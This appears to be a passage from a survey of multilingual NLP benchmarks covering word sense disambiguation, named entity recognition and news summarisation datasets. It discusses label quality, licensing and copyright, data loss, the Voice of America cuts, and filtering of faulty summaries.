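Some of the labels that survive are wrong. Hauer, Kondrak and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Sense Annotation via Translations*, attribute bad labels to free translations that express a different concept, mistranslations, mismatched words and gaps in BabelNet. When they filtered out suspect labels, the average score of a system trained on the rest rose from 62.2 to 66.9. They tested the system in four large European languages. They write that their method would also work for low-resource languages, but there were no test sets to try it on.

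For their benchmark, Pasini, Raganato and Navigli trained a multilingual model, XLM-R, either on English labels alone or on labels machine-translated into the test language. Training on English gave the better score in 13 of 15 languages. In French, the model scored 83.9 with English labels and 71.4 with translated ones. The translated sets were also smaller, so errors in the translated labels may not explain all of the gap.

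### Test sentences from dictionaries

XL-WSD uses a third method for most of its languages. Wordnet entries often include an example sentence, and the entry already gives the meaning of the word being illustrated. The Danish entry for *laks* (salmon), for instance, has a sentence about Bornholm's fishing industry that contains the word. Pasini and colleagues turned such sentences into test items in 13 languages, which gave them more than 70,000 labels without new annotation. The benchmark also includes older competition data and covers 18 languages in total.

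Fifteen of the 18 languages are European, and the others are Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The method needs a wordnet with examples, so it cannot be used for a language without one. Lexicographers also pick examples to make a meaning clear, so the sentences may be easier than ordinary text. To give all 18 languages the same inventory, the benchmark includes only concepts that English WordNet also lists. A Basque word therefore cannot be tested on a meaning that English WordNet lacks. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be a faithful dictionary of the other languages.

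The tests also vary widely in difficulty. In the table, the baseline is the score for always choosing a word's most common meaning according to BabelNet, and the XLM-R score is for the model trained only on English.

| Language | Test labels | Different words | Meanings per word | Baseline | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 6,333 | 4,389 | 1.2 | 63 | 72 |
| German | 862 | 421 | 1.6 | 76 | 83 |
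| Basque | 1,580 | 771 | 3.2 | 33 | 47 |
| Slovenian | 2,032 | 104 | 3.5 | 37 | 68 |
| English | 8,062 | 2,882 | 3.7 | 63 | 76 |
| Spanish | 1,851 | 847 | 5.0 | 56 | 76 |

German has the highest score, but XLM-R gains only seven points over the baseline there. In Slovenian it gains more than thirty, on a test of just 104 different words. The last column therefore doesn't establish that XLM-R understands German words better than Slovenian ones. Later results need the same caution. *SANDWiCH* (2025) reports a score of 84.1 for its WSD system in Croatian, which it treats as a low-resource language, but more than 60% of the words in the Croatian test have only one listed meaning.

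### Same meaning or different?

In the simpler word-in-context task, a system classifies whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For "A bat flew out of the cave" and "He swung the bat", the answer is no. The system doesn't have to choose either meaning from an inventory, or even identify what the meanings are.

*SenWiCh* provides tests of word meaning in ten languages, several of which had little or nothing of the kind before: Azerbaijani, Kannada, Korean, Marathi, Polish, Punjabi, Swahili, Telugu, Urdu and Vietnamese. Native speakers labelled about 31,000 sentences for 454 words. *SenWiCh* describes all ten languages as low-resource, although Joshi and colleagues put Korean in their second-highest resource class.

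The simpler task still required dictionaries, text and annotators, and the tests are small. The Vietnamese data covers 11 words, and only about four would be in the test set under the team's rules for splitting the data. XLM-R, trained on English pairs, scored from 62% in Telugu to 82% in Marathi, compared with about 50% for guessing. Part of that difference may come from the choice of words, since there are so few in each language. Further training in the target language raised the Swahili score from 69% to 77% but lowered the Polish score from 79% to 65%, another sign that the datasets are too small for stable results.

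The selection tool may also introduce a bias. XLM-R was one of the models that helped annotators find sentences for several of the languages, and Goworek and colleagues then tested XLM-R on the resulting sentences. Sentences the model had already grouped clearly are probably easier for it. The team also collected similar numbers of sentences for each meaning, so a meaning that makes up 4% of real uses counts as much as the common one. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would misread words in a newspaper.

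### Names from Wikipedia links

Names are easier to annotate than word meanings because annotators need written guidelines and a few labels, usually person, location and organisation, but no dictionary of meanings. Even so, hand-labelled data was scarce enough that Al-Rfou, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *POLYGLOT-NER* (2014), looked for a way to do without it in 40 languages.

One project used the links in Wikipedia to label names. If a phrase links to an article that Freebase, a public database of facts, lists as a person, the phrase gets the label "person". But Wikipedia's editors normally link a name only at its first mention. Links to named entities cover 2.3% of the words in English Wikipedia, whereas names make up 16.8% of a hand-labelled English news collection. A system trained on the links alone therefore learns to leave most names unlabelled, and it scored below 10 out of 100.

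Al-Rfou and colleagues gave the linked names more weight in training and copied each label to every other appearance of the same word in the article, so that "Chomsky" would count as a person after "Noam Chomsky" had. With both fixes, scores on hand-labelled tests reached 71 in English, 63 in Spanish and 60 in Dutch. Remaining errors included missed nationalities, confusion between places and organisations, and mistakes on organisation names that contain ordinary words such as "River" or "House".

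Where a language had no hand-labelled test, the team made one by machine translation, so a low score could come from the NER system or from the translation. The quality of the training labels also varies, since Freebase identified 35% of English Wikipedia articles as named entities but only 9% of Hindi ones. Automatic labels are still common in NER. WikiAnn, an automatically labelled dataset covering 282 languages, is often used as a multilingual benchmark.

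### Names labelled by hand

MasakhaNER shows that hand annotation can produce tests of names in languages with little data. Its first version contains local news in ten African languages, with labels for people, places, organisations and dates. The second covers 20 languages and usually has more data for each. For example, the Luo test set grew from 185 sentences to 1,474.

Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024), in *OpenNER 1.0*, gathered this and other hand-labelled data into one collection of 36 datasets in 52 languages. They accepted a dataset only if

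- anyone could download it without asking permission or signing an agreement;
- people had labelled all of it, following written guidelines;
- it dealt with general names rather than, for example, genes or chemicals;
- it was large enough for both training and testing;
- it came already divided into words, in a format that the team could convert.

By these rules, MasakhaNER supplies 21 of the 52 languages, or 40%. Palen-Michel and colleagues say that African languages are overrepresented relative to the rest of the world. Europe is also well covered, but the collection has little from Asia and South America beyond the majority languages of the larger countries.

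Asian datasets do exist, but many are not in a usable state. In most NER data, one mark shows the first word of a name and another shows that the name continues. Without these marks, a program can't tell whether two neighbouring words are one name or two. Palen-Michel and colleagues rejected four datasets for faults of this kind:

| Dataset | Fault |
|---|---|
| South and Southeast Asian languages (2008) | some labels are blank or belong to no known type |
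| Bengali (2019) | 311 impossible sequences of marks |
| Hindi, Odia, Telugu and Urdu (2024) | 1,662 labels with the mark missing |
| Burmese (2025) | 2,980 impossible sequences of marks |

In the third dataset, Telugu has 1,420 faults, Odia has 30 and Urdu has 16, one of which is in the test set. Someone who reads Urdu could probably correct all 16 in less than an hour. The gap in the collection for Urdu therefore comes less from a lack of annotation than from a lack of anyone to finish and maintain it.

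### One name, two correct labels

Even careful hand-labelled datasets may differ in what counts as a correct answer. Palen-Michel and colleagues note that some label a name by its use in the sentence, while others label it by what it normally refers to. In the invented sentence "The march ended outside Safaricom", the name of the Kenyan telephone company is a location under the first rule, because it refers to the company's building, and an organisation under the second.

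Suppose two tests, A and B, follow these two rules. Each test contains 100 names, of which 20 are company names used to refer to places. System 1 always labels company names as organisations, and System 2 labels them according to how they are used. Both systems find every name and make no other mistakes.

| | Test A: label by use | Test B: label by kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label for "Safaricom" | location | organisation |
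| Score of System 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Score of System 2 | 100 | 80 |

If the tests were in different languages, a paper that reported only System 1 would seem to show that the system handles names much better in the language of Test B. The 20-point difference would come entirely from the guidelines.

Datasets also differ in where they mark the beginning and end of a name. One may include the title in "President Ruto" and another leave it out, and the usual scoring gives no credit for a partly correct name. The number of labels also varies, from three in the Slovak part of one multilingual dataset to 25 in the Kazakh dataset. OpenNER has a second version with only people, places and organisations, and *Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages* (Ulčar, Žagar and colleagues, 2021) reduces the labels in nine languages to the same three. This makes the lists match, but Safaricom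 would still be labelled a place in one dataset and an organisation in another. Scores are easier to compare within MasakhaNER, where all the languages share one set of labels.

### Money, people and English task lists

Cost is the best-documented reason for the gaps, and it also affects well-resourced languages. The French test in XL-WSD has 1,160 labels, all for nouns, and the German one has 862. Both languages have ample text, dictionaries and educated speakers, but few people seem to have been willing to pay for the work, perhaps because an English test already existed.

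A shortage of trained annotators is harder to separate from a shortage of money. The first MasakhaNER paper covers ten languages and has 61 authors. Such a project can involve many people, but they can be found if someone organises them. Low academic credit is another plausible cause, since a new model tends to attract more attention than a new test. However, the papers describe datasets that were built, so they cannot show why others were never started.

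Copying English task lists has a clearer effect. When Ulčar and colleagues set out to make a Slovene version of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English tests, they had to leave out its word-in-context test, which, they write, "cannot be translated and would have to be conceived anew". This is because words in two languages rarely share the same set of meanings. In an example from *SenWiCh*, English "movement" and Polish "ruch" can both refer to physical motion or to a political cause, but "ruch" can also mean traffic, and "movement" can also mean part of a symphony. An English pair of sentences using "movement" for politics and for a symphony would need two different Polish words, so the Polish pair would have no shared word to compare.

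A lack of money also limited which tests the Slovene project could translate. In one set of yes-or-no questions, professional translators translated only 30 of the 3,245 test items, while Google's system translated the whole set. Teams that start from a list of English tasks tend to keep those that translate easily and drop those that depend on the words of a particular language.

### Are these tests still needed?

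Some researchers would reply that these gaps matter less than they used to. Older systems often identified names and word meanings in separate steps first, but a general-purpose language model goes straight from an article to a summary, so it may seem better to test the summary. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) cites a survey by Roberto Navigli, one of the makers of XL-WSD, who argues that word sense disambiguation is still useful, now as a way to diagnose what a model knows about words.

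Language models now do well at the task in English. The same paper lists 2025 scores of 86.5 for a small fine-tuned Llama model and 83.2 for GPT-4o. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so they do not show which model is better. The paper tests 57 models and scores the same answers against three sets of labels, including its own corrected set, because label errors had begun to obscure differences between models.

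There is much less evidence from other languages. *BALANCER* (2026) includes a new set of 1,205 cases that are hard for smaller language models, all in French, German, Italian or Spanish. Five years earlier, Pasini and colleagues had complained that multilingual work centred on these same four languages. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models disambiguate words better in higher-resource languages. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), which compares the word-in-context task with full word sense disambiguation, leaves other languages to future work and warns that the boundaries between meanings may differ between languages.

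OpenNER compares models on names in all 52 languages. Two general-purpose models, Aya Expanse and QwQ, averaged about 61 when given five examples in the prompt, while the best of the much smaller models that the team fine-tuned averaged 85. But the two larger models date from late 2024 and officially support only 23 and 29 languages, and the team tried only simple prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

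For summarisation, the reply is largely right. If there is money for only one new dataset in Yoruba, a few hundred summaries written and checked by Yoruba speakers would be more useful for judging summarisers than a test of word meaning that took the same hours to make. But the argument holds only if somebody will pay for the summaries instead. OpenNER has no data on names for the indigenous languages of the Americas, and the benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited have no summarisation test for them either.

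## Licences, copyright and access to test data

Even after somebody has paid for and built a test, other researchers may be unable to get it. Most summarisation datasets consist of articles from newspapers, broadcasters or news agencies, and the people who collect the articles rarely own the copyright. They have to decide whether to publish the texts anyway, which affects who can use the test and whether anyone can repeat a result.

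### Three ways to release a dataset

Dahan and Stanovsky distinguish three forms of release. In one, a benchmark's makers post the texts and summaries for anyone to download, often on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. A laboratory can then test a new model on exactly the items that another laboratory used years earlier. Open posting also raises the risk of contamination, because companies that gather web text to train models may also gather the test.

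Other dataset creators publish only a list of web addresses, or a program that finds the pages, and users download the articles from the publishers' sites. Newsroom, a large English collection, and MassiveSumm, a collection of news in many languages, work this way. Dahan and Stanovsky see a trend towards this approach and suggest that legal concerns may explain it. It avoids republishing the articles, but users get the pages as they are on the day of the download.

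Some datasets are available only on request. Users fill in a form or write to the makers, and may have to sign an agreement. They then get identical copies, and the text stays off the open web. But somebody has to answer the request, perhaps long after the student who built the dataset has left the university. Palen-Michel and colleagues wanted OpenNER, their collection of named entity recognition (NER) datasets, to be a benchmark that anyone could run automatically, so they left out datasets with obstacles of this kind. These were the terms they found in 2024:

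| Dataset | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | users must request the source text from NIST, a US standards agency |
| OntoNotes | users must request the source text from the LDC, a data distributor |
| EVALITA 2009 (Italian) | available only on request |
| Wojood (Arabic) | a sample is public, the rest is available on request |
| LORELEI (less-resourced languages) | users must pay |

The first two are perhaps the most famous NER datasets, so a request form evidently doesn't stop a dataset from becoming popular. The LORELEI fee probably matters more, since researchers who work on less-resourced languages have few alternatives and often little money.

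Dataset makers can also publish only part of a test. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (Aumiller, Fan and Gertz, 2023) describes Swisstext, a German dataset built from Wikipedia, whose makers kept the test set's reference summaries private. A model cannot have memorised unpublished references. But outsiders cannot compute scores themselves, so they can no longer use the test if the makers stop scoring submissions.

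### When web pages disappear

Suppose a team publishes the addresses of 1,000 news articles as a test set. Laboratory A downloads all the articles in 2022 and tests Model X. By 2026 one of the newspapers has closed its website, so Laboratory B can download only 800 articles to test Model Y. That newspaper ran short reports with summaries close to the text, which would have been easy for any model to summarise.

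| | ROUGE-2 on 800 surviving articles | ROUGE-2 on 200 lost articles | Published ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (Laboratory A) | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| Model Y (Laboratory B) | 13 | 23, if anyone could test it | 13 |

Model X's published score is (800 × 12 + 200 × 22) ÷ 1,000 = 14. Model Y is a point better on both groups of articles and would have scored 15 on the full list. It looks a point worse than Model X, even though both laboratories can truthfully say they used the same dataset.

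The web pages used in a test often vanish together, because a publisher closes, redesigns its site or puts its archive behind a paywall. This is more serious than random loss, which would mostly add noise. A test for a small language may draw on a single news site, so it could disappear all at once. Pages that survive may also change as editors correct or update them. Dahan and Stanovsky note that test makers sometimes reduce the problem by linking to saved snapshots of the pages.

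Laboratories can also help without republishing any articles. If Laboratory A had published Model X's score for each article, Laboratory B could have averaged the scores for the 800 articles that survive and compared 12 with 13. With a list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each text, Laboratory B could also have identified which articles had changed.

### Datasets withdrawn or in doubt

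A dataset can become unavailable even when the copyright owner released it. In 2008, the New York Times published a corpus of its own articles with about 600,000 summaries. Library scientists wrote these summaries for the purpose, whereas many datasets use a headline or opening paragraph. Dahan and Stanovsky report that the corpus has been withdrawn but give no reason. Anyone without a copy can no longer check earlier papers' results on it.

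Dahan and Stanovsky also cite a 2022 paper that calls CNN/Daily Mail and XSum "legally questionable". This is the opinion of researchers, and they mention no court ruling against either dataset. Both datasets are in English, but the doubt extends to other languages because the multilingual XL-Sum, like XSum, consists of BBC articles. If the BBC objected and the makers took XL-Sum down, many languages would lose one of their few summarisation tests at the same time.

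Palen-Michel and Lignos (2022) report in *LR-Sum* that MassiveSumm covers most of the languages in XL-Sum and in their own dataset, with more articles, but is hard to redistribute because of copyright. Aumiller and colleagues count about 480,000 items in German alone. So for many languages, users have to rebuild the largest collection themselves.

Urlana, Chen and colleagues (2023) object to this arrangement in *PMIndiaSum*, a dataset of Indian government news. They point out that MassiveSumm and Vārta, a collection of Indian headlines, are released as web addresses and scripts without a check on what the copyright owners allow, and argue that this passes the risk and responsibility to the user. A large university may have a legal office that can judge the risk, but a volunteer group working on its own language probably does not.

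Nobody knows how many datasets have been lost. Dahan and Stanovsky leave them out of their survey, and Palen-Michel and colleagues write that the data behind many older NER papers no longer exists in any form they could use. Both collections therefore include only surviving datasets.

### German datasets that were never released

German has far more data than most languages, but some of its summarisation research uses texts that outsiders have never seen. Aumiller and colleagues give two examples. Experiments published in 2019 used German Press Agency articles of which there is no public record. A later paper used about 11,000 radiology reports, which were not released because they are sensitive.

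A news agency could license a small test set, perhaps of old articles with little commercial value. The obstacle with the radiology reports is patients' privacy, which a copyright licence would not address. Researchers could remove names and dates, but a rare illness may still identify someone. It might be more practical for the hospital to keep the reports and run other people's models on them.

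Aumiller and colleagues also tried to reproduce the scores of German summarisers. Seven of the 12 systems they list were public. They couldn't get two of these to run, and they matched the published score to within half a ROUGE point for only one. Most of the public systems had been trained or tested on MLSUM, a news dataset that anyone can download, so missing data is not the main explanation. Researchers need access to the test data to check a result, but the developers also have to publish the model, the settings and any filtering of the data.

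### What the licences forbid

Three common restrictions affect different people.

| Restriction | What it forbids | Example of someone it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | use aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment | a company that wants to train a product on the data |
| Share-alike | sharing an adapted version under other terms | a team that wants to merge the data into a collection with a freer licence |
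| No redistribution | passing on the texts, even free of charge | a researcher who has corrected errors and wants to publish the repaired test |

Palen-Michel and Lignos give XL-Sum's licence as CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence. It requires users to credit the makers ("BY"), forbids commercial use ("NC") and has a share-alike condition ("SA"). LR-Sum consists of news from the US broadcaster Voice of America. Its licence, CC BY 4.0, also requires credit but allows commercial use and has no share-alike condition.

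A university can therefore test a model on either dataset, publish the scores and share a corrected version of the data. A company can do the same with LR-Sum, but its position with XL-Sum is less clear. Training a paid product on the data would almost certainly count as commercial use, but a company that only publishes a test score for a research model could argue that this is research. Cautious lawyers may still advise against testing on XL-Sum. The public would then have fewer results for commercial models in languages that XL-Sum covers and LR-Sum doesn't, such as Yoruba and Igbo.

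The licences also affect how researchers can combine XL-Sum and LR-Sum. XL-Sum has 4,281 Korean items and LR-Sum has 13,123, so together they offer about four times as many as XL-Sum alone. A team may train a model on both, as Palen-Michel and Lignos did with their training data. If the team rewrites the items into a single new dataset and shares it, the adapted XL-Sum material must stay under XL-Sum's terms, which prohibit commercial use, even though LR-Sum's licence permits it. Two share-alike licences can also be incompatible. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, which permits commercial use, so nobody can blend it with XL-Sum into one adapted text and satisfy both licences.

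A Creative Commons licence covers only rights that the person granting it holds. Hasan and colleagues collected the articles in XL-Sum from BBC websites with their own crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages. Unless the BBC agreed, a user could obey every condition of XL-Sum's licence and still infringe the BBC's copyright. Palen-Michel and Lignos make this criticism of many multilingual news datasets. They wrongly describe the BBC as privately funded, when British households pay for most of it through a compulsory fee, but its articles are under copyright either way.

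Anyone who runs a word sense disambiguation test must also accept the licence of the sense inventory it uses, which is a list of word meanings. Princeton lets anyone use, change and redistribute its English WordNet for free, even commercially. BabelNet, a multilingual network used in much of the work on other languages, is free only for non-commercial research. The University of Tübingen asks users of GermaNet, a German wordnet, to sign an agreement, and charges companies.

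### Research copies in European and US law

The European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the analysis of texts or data by computer. Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may store the copies securely and keep them to verify results, and publishers cannot remove this right by contract. Article 4 applies to everyone, including companies, but they may keep the copies only for as long as the analysis requires. Publishers can opt out of Article 4, for example with a machine-readable notice on their websites.

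Neither exception allows a researcher to publish the copies. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act does allow researchers to share them for non-commercial research with a defined group for joint work, and with individual outsiders to check the quality of the research. They must end this access once the work or the check is over. So a German university could collect 5,000 news articles, test a summariser and show the articles to a reviewer, but it could not rely on these rules to post the articles on Hugging Face.

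Many dataset makers publish lists of web addresses instead of the articles themselves, partly so that each laboratory can make its own copy under its own country's copyright exception. This works less well across borders, because a list compiled legally in Germany gives a team in Ghana or Nepal no right to copy the articles. For languages spoken mainly outside Europe, the researchers best placed to judge the summaries may therefore have the weaker legal position.

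The United States has no comparable exception specifically for research copies. Section 107 of its Copyright Act permits "fair use", and courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine, partly because users could see only short extracts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a district judge treated training a model on lawfully bought books as fair use, but not building a permanent library from pirated copies.

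Neither case concerned a summarisation test, but by analogy, a laboratory that copies articles privately to score a model has a stronger defence than one that posts them in full, because readers could use the posted copies instead of the originals. However, a court would consider this defence only after somebody sued, and few university groups could afford the case.

Publishers have good reasons to be wary of sharing their articles. News agencies sell text, so a free archive would compete with their product. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that their models could reproduce its articles and take away readers and income. Publishers also correct false reports and sometimes have to remove articles, but they cannot change or delete copies that others have downloaded.

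Researchers reply that a test set of 500 articles cannot replace a newspaper, and that results nobody can check are of little value. Palen-Michel and Lignos also want others to be free to annotate the data, for example by marking errors in the references. Such annotations are hard to use without the text. The argument for sharing is stronger for small, old test sets than for large training sets that include recent news, but many makers release both under one licence.

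### Text from public bodies

Some dataset makers avoid the dispute by using text that a public body lets anyone reuse. Palen-Michel and Lignos built LR-Sum from Voice of America articles, which they describe as in the public domain. The US government funds Voice of America, and US law gives no domestic copyright protection to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs. LR-Sum covers 40 languages, including Albanian, Khmer, Lao and Haitian Creole, which XL-Sum lacks.

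Urlana and colleagues built their dataset from the website of India's prime minister, which publishes the same news in many languages. The dataset has 76,680 article-headline pairs in 14 languages, including Manipuri, which most datasets omit, and is licensed under CC BY 4.0. Its legal basis differs from LR-Sum's because the Indian government holds copyright in its works and permits redistribution through the website's policy. The prime minister's office could set stricter terms for future articles.

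Relying on a single public source also limits what a test can show. Urlana and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards political news and headline-like summaries, and warn that a government's values may differ from those of the people who use the data. The articles date from 2014 to early 2023, when Narendra Modi was India's only prime minister. A model could learn one press office's stock phrases and score well without being able to summarise a report critical of the government.

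The test items are narrower still, because they come only from the 232 articles that exist in all 14 languages. Urlana and colleagues reserved these so that a model would not see an article in one language and be tested on it in another. They split the articles equally between development and testing, which leaves 116 test articles per language. They note that articles translated into every language may be more important than the rest, or easier to translate.

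Public bodies can also supply legal texts. Aumiller and colleagues describe a German dataset of about 100,000 court rulings and EUR-Lex-Sum, a dataset of European Union legal acts with summaries by expert writers. But governments mostly publish in official languages, so a language without official status may have no such source. Urlana and colleagues worry that data in widely spoken languages could further marginalise smaller ones.

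### Voice of America since 2025

Voice of America, the source of LR-Sum, worked in 49 languages until the Trump administration shut down most of it in March 2025. A year later it had about 130 staff and worked in six languages, according to Shinn (2026), who summarises a report by the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. By October 2026 it worked in eight, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by Save VOA, a group campaigning against the cuts.

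Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that weekly programming in Pashto, Dari and Urdu, three of the languages in LR-Sum, fell from 222 hours to five, and that the Urdu service closed. LR-Sum has nearly 50,000 articles in these languages. The hours are for broadcasts, so they do not measure exactly how much the output of written articles fell, but the closed Urdu service will produce no new articles.

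Courts have ruled against the administration several times. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered 1,042 Voice of America employees back to work (Michigan Public, *Judge orders 1,000 Voice of America staffers back to work*, 2026). In September the same judge was still asking the government how far it had complied, according to Save VOA. In November an appeals court ruled that officials had no authority to dismiss the broadcaster's director without an independent board's approval (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026). More language services may reopen as a result, but the number rose only from six to eight between March and October.

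None of this damages the existing dataset. Palen-Michel and Lignos built LR-Sum from a fixed collection of articles dated 1 October 2022, and they distribute the texts themselves under a licence that lets anyone keep and share a copy. If they had released a list of web addresses instead, the dataset would now depend on the government keeping the old pages online.

The cuts do affect what researchers can add. The collection behind LR-Sum used to grow as Voice of America published new articles, and some languages needed that growth because LR-Sum has only 115 items in Tigrinya and 182 in Tibetan. Palen-Michel and Lignos left out Oromo and Lingala because only 29 and three articles, respectively, passed their filters. A few more years of news might have provided enough articles to include both.

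Fresh text also helps avoid contamination. Every article in LR-Sum had been online for years before the developers of today's models finished collecting their training data. Researchers could guard against memorised answers by making a new test from articles published after a model's training data ends. Voice of America is now down to eight languages, so it can no longer supply such a test for at least 30 of the 40 languages in LR-Sum. BBC articles could fill the gap for the languages the BBC still covers, but researchers would again be copying text under copyright.

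New Voice of America articles may also differ from the old ones. The Reporters Committee writes that officials justified the cuts by citing disagreements with the broadcaster's content. Save VOA reports that journalists suing the government allege it now restricts their reporting according to viewpoint. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Anyone who extends LR-Sum with articles from 2026 should report scores for the old and new items separately, because editorial changes could be mistaken for changes in model performance.

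## What inspection of the summarisation datasets found

Several teams have checked whether the summaries in the large news datasets fit their articles, with very different results. One found that 91% of a sample of Hindi summaries in XL-Sum conveyed what the article was about. Another ran XL-Sum's whole Hindi section through a filter, and fewer than 3% of the article-summary pairs passed. The way the datasets were created and what each team expected of a summary help explain how both findings can be right.

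### How programs collect summaries

Much of the research outside English relies on four news collections: XL-Sum, LR-Sum, MLSUM and MassiveSumm. Their summaries are short texts that a program took from the articles' web pages, and none were written for the datasets.

For XL-Sum, Hasan and colleagues used a program that took a BBC article's bold paragraph as the summary if

- it was one of the first two paragraphs;
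- bold text and links made up at least 95% of it;
- the rest of the article was at least twice as long.

Everything else except the headline became the source text, including picture captions. XSum, the earlier English dataset, uses the first line of a BBC article as the summary instead, but Hasan and colleagues found that this line often gave the author's name or a date.

XL-Sum has two versions. According to *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026), the newer one has more data, larger evaluation sets and better extraction, and adds Traditional Chinese. The two versions probably explain why papers disagree about the dataset's size. The original paper lists 11,308 Telugu pairs, for example, while a later inspection counted 13,025.

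Voice of America articles have no bold paragraph, so Palen-Michel and Lignos built LR-Sum from the description field attached to each page. Some descriptions are real summaries, but others repeat the article's first lines, introduce the author or explain what Voice of America is. The team removed descriptions that were very short, ended in an ellipsis or largely repeated the opening sentences. They also listed 254 stock sentences to delete, such as a Turkish one telling readers where to find highlights from the American press.

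Even after this filtering, some of LR-Sum's summaries stay very close to the article's wording. On average, only 6% of the words in an Urdu summary do not appear in the article, compared with 9% in Persian, 11% in French and 42% in Korean. In XL-Sum's French summaries, the figure is 35%. A model could do well on LR-Sum's Urdu test by selecting and rearranging words from the article, so a high score there is weak evidence of abstractive skill.

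MLSUM applies the approach of CNN/Daily Mail to newspapers in French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, pairing each article with the summary section on its page. MassiveSumm is much larger, with 28.8 million articles in 92 languages. Varab and Schluter (*MassiveSumm*, 2021) note that good summaries are expensive to create, and that digital archives and the advertising of news on social media offer another source. The dataset's documentation describes the data as "noisy and recall-oriented", meaning that its makers preferred collecting too much to missing usable pairs.

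| Collection | Source | Languages | Text used as the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL-Sum | BBC | 44 | bold opening paragraph |
| LR-Sum | Voice of America | 40 | page description |
| MLSUM | newspapers | 5 | summary section of the page |
| MassiveSumm | many news sites | 92 | automatically extracted summary text |

### Facts missing from the article

Distant supervision means using a text written for another purpose as if it were a summary. Dahan and Stanovsky classify 43% of the 133 datasets in their survey as distantly supervised, including those that use headlines, subheadings or the abstracts of scientific papers. They call it "natural" supervision when the existing text was written as a summary, like the bullet points on CNN's articles. Only 35 datasets have summaries created specially for them, so about three-quarters use text that already existed.

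Summarisation datasets often use the standfirst, the short introduction between a headline and the main text, as the reference summary. In an invented example, the standfirst is "Floods have killed 12 people in the northern town of Kesu and closed its only hospital." The article continues: "Rescue workers reached the town on Tuesday. 'We carried patients out by boat,' said one doctor. The health ministry has promised a field clinic."

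The reporter assumes that readers have seen the standfirst and does not repeat the death toll or the town's name. The dataset's makers have to remove the standfirst from the source text so that models can't copy it, but this also removes facts that the reference summary contains. One model produces "Rescuers took patients out of the town by boat", which the remaining text supports, and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.24. Another produces "Floods have killed 20 people in the town" and gets 0.58, even though the remaining text mentions no deaths and the number is wrong.

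Hasan and colleagues measured how often this happens in XL-Sum. They hired evaluators with native or bilingual proficiency in ten widely spoken languages to judge about 250 article-summary pairs in each language. Two evaluators judged every pair. A summary counted as conveying what the article was about only if both said it did, and as containing information that a reader could not infer from the article if either said so. The last column below combines the two results.

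| Language | Conveys what the article is about | Of these, adds outside information | On topic with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98% | 25% | 73% |
| French | 99% | 27% | 73% |
| Indonesian | 98% | 28% | 71% |
| Bengali | 91% | 27% | 67% |
| Chinese | 93% | 30% | 66% |
| English | 100% | 37% | 62% |
| Hindi | 91% | 31% | 62% |
| Russian | 96% | 39% | 59% |
| Portuguese | 88% | 39% | 54% |
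| Spanish | 85% | 43% | 48% |

Direct contradictions between summary and article were very rare. More than three-quarters of the summaries with outside information added only small details, such as a first name, a job title or the full form of "NHS". Roughly 8% of pairs had more substantial additions. The summaries that failed the first question came mostly from opinion pieces and blogs, where the bold paragraph did not give the main point.

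The problem is worse for very short articles. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that English XL-Sum articles of under 100 words "very frequently" had summaries containing information missing from the article. This finding comes from a spot check, and the paper gives no exact rate.

Whether an opening sentence works as a summary also depends on the website. Before building PMIndiaSum from Indian government news, Urlana and colleagues had three native speakers each of English, Hindi and Telugu judge 50 articles in their language. By majority vote, the first sentence was a summary in 45 of the Hindi articles, 35 of the Telugu and 28 of the English. The headline was a summary in at least 47 of the 50 articles in each language, so the team used headlines as the dataset's summaries.

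### Copied summaries in German

Aumiller and colleagues inspected seven German datasets, including MLSUM and the German part of MassiveSumm. Their filter works in any language because it compares only lengths and strings of characters. It removes a pair if

- the article or summary is empty or very short (for most datasets, under 50 characters for the article or 20 for the summary);
- the article and summary are identical;
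- the article is less than 25% longer than the summary;
- the summary is a continuous passage copied from the article;
- the article or the summary has already appeared in another pair.

The last check matters most when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, because the model may then have been trained on the answer. Two different articles with the same summary also suggest that the program collected the wrong text.

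This had happened often in MassiveSumm. One "article" was a cookie notice, and some texts were only prompts to log in to read more. The line "Leben und Kultur in Europa" (life and culture in Europe) was the summary for both an item about virtual mountaineering and one about historical documents. Aumiller and colleagues suspect that the program misread the layout of certain websites. In MLSUM, the main fault was that summaries were copied word for word from the article.

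The filter affected more than 25% of the samples across all splits (training, validation and test) of MLSUM and MassiveSumm. The other five datasets had far fewer faults. The study reports that over 50% of MLSUM's training set is unsuitable for abstractive summarisation.

A copied passage can still be a good summary. But if many references are copied, a model can learn to copy, and copying will raise its score on the test. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 articles, 300 references copy the article's opening. One model always copies the opening, and another writes its own summaries.

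| | Score on 300 copied references | Score on 700 others | Full test | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 90 | 18 | 39.6 | 18 |
| Rewriting model | 35 | 22 | 25.9 | 22 |

The copying model leads by almost 14 points on the full test and trails by four after filtering.

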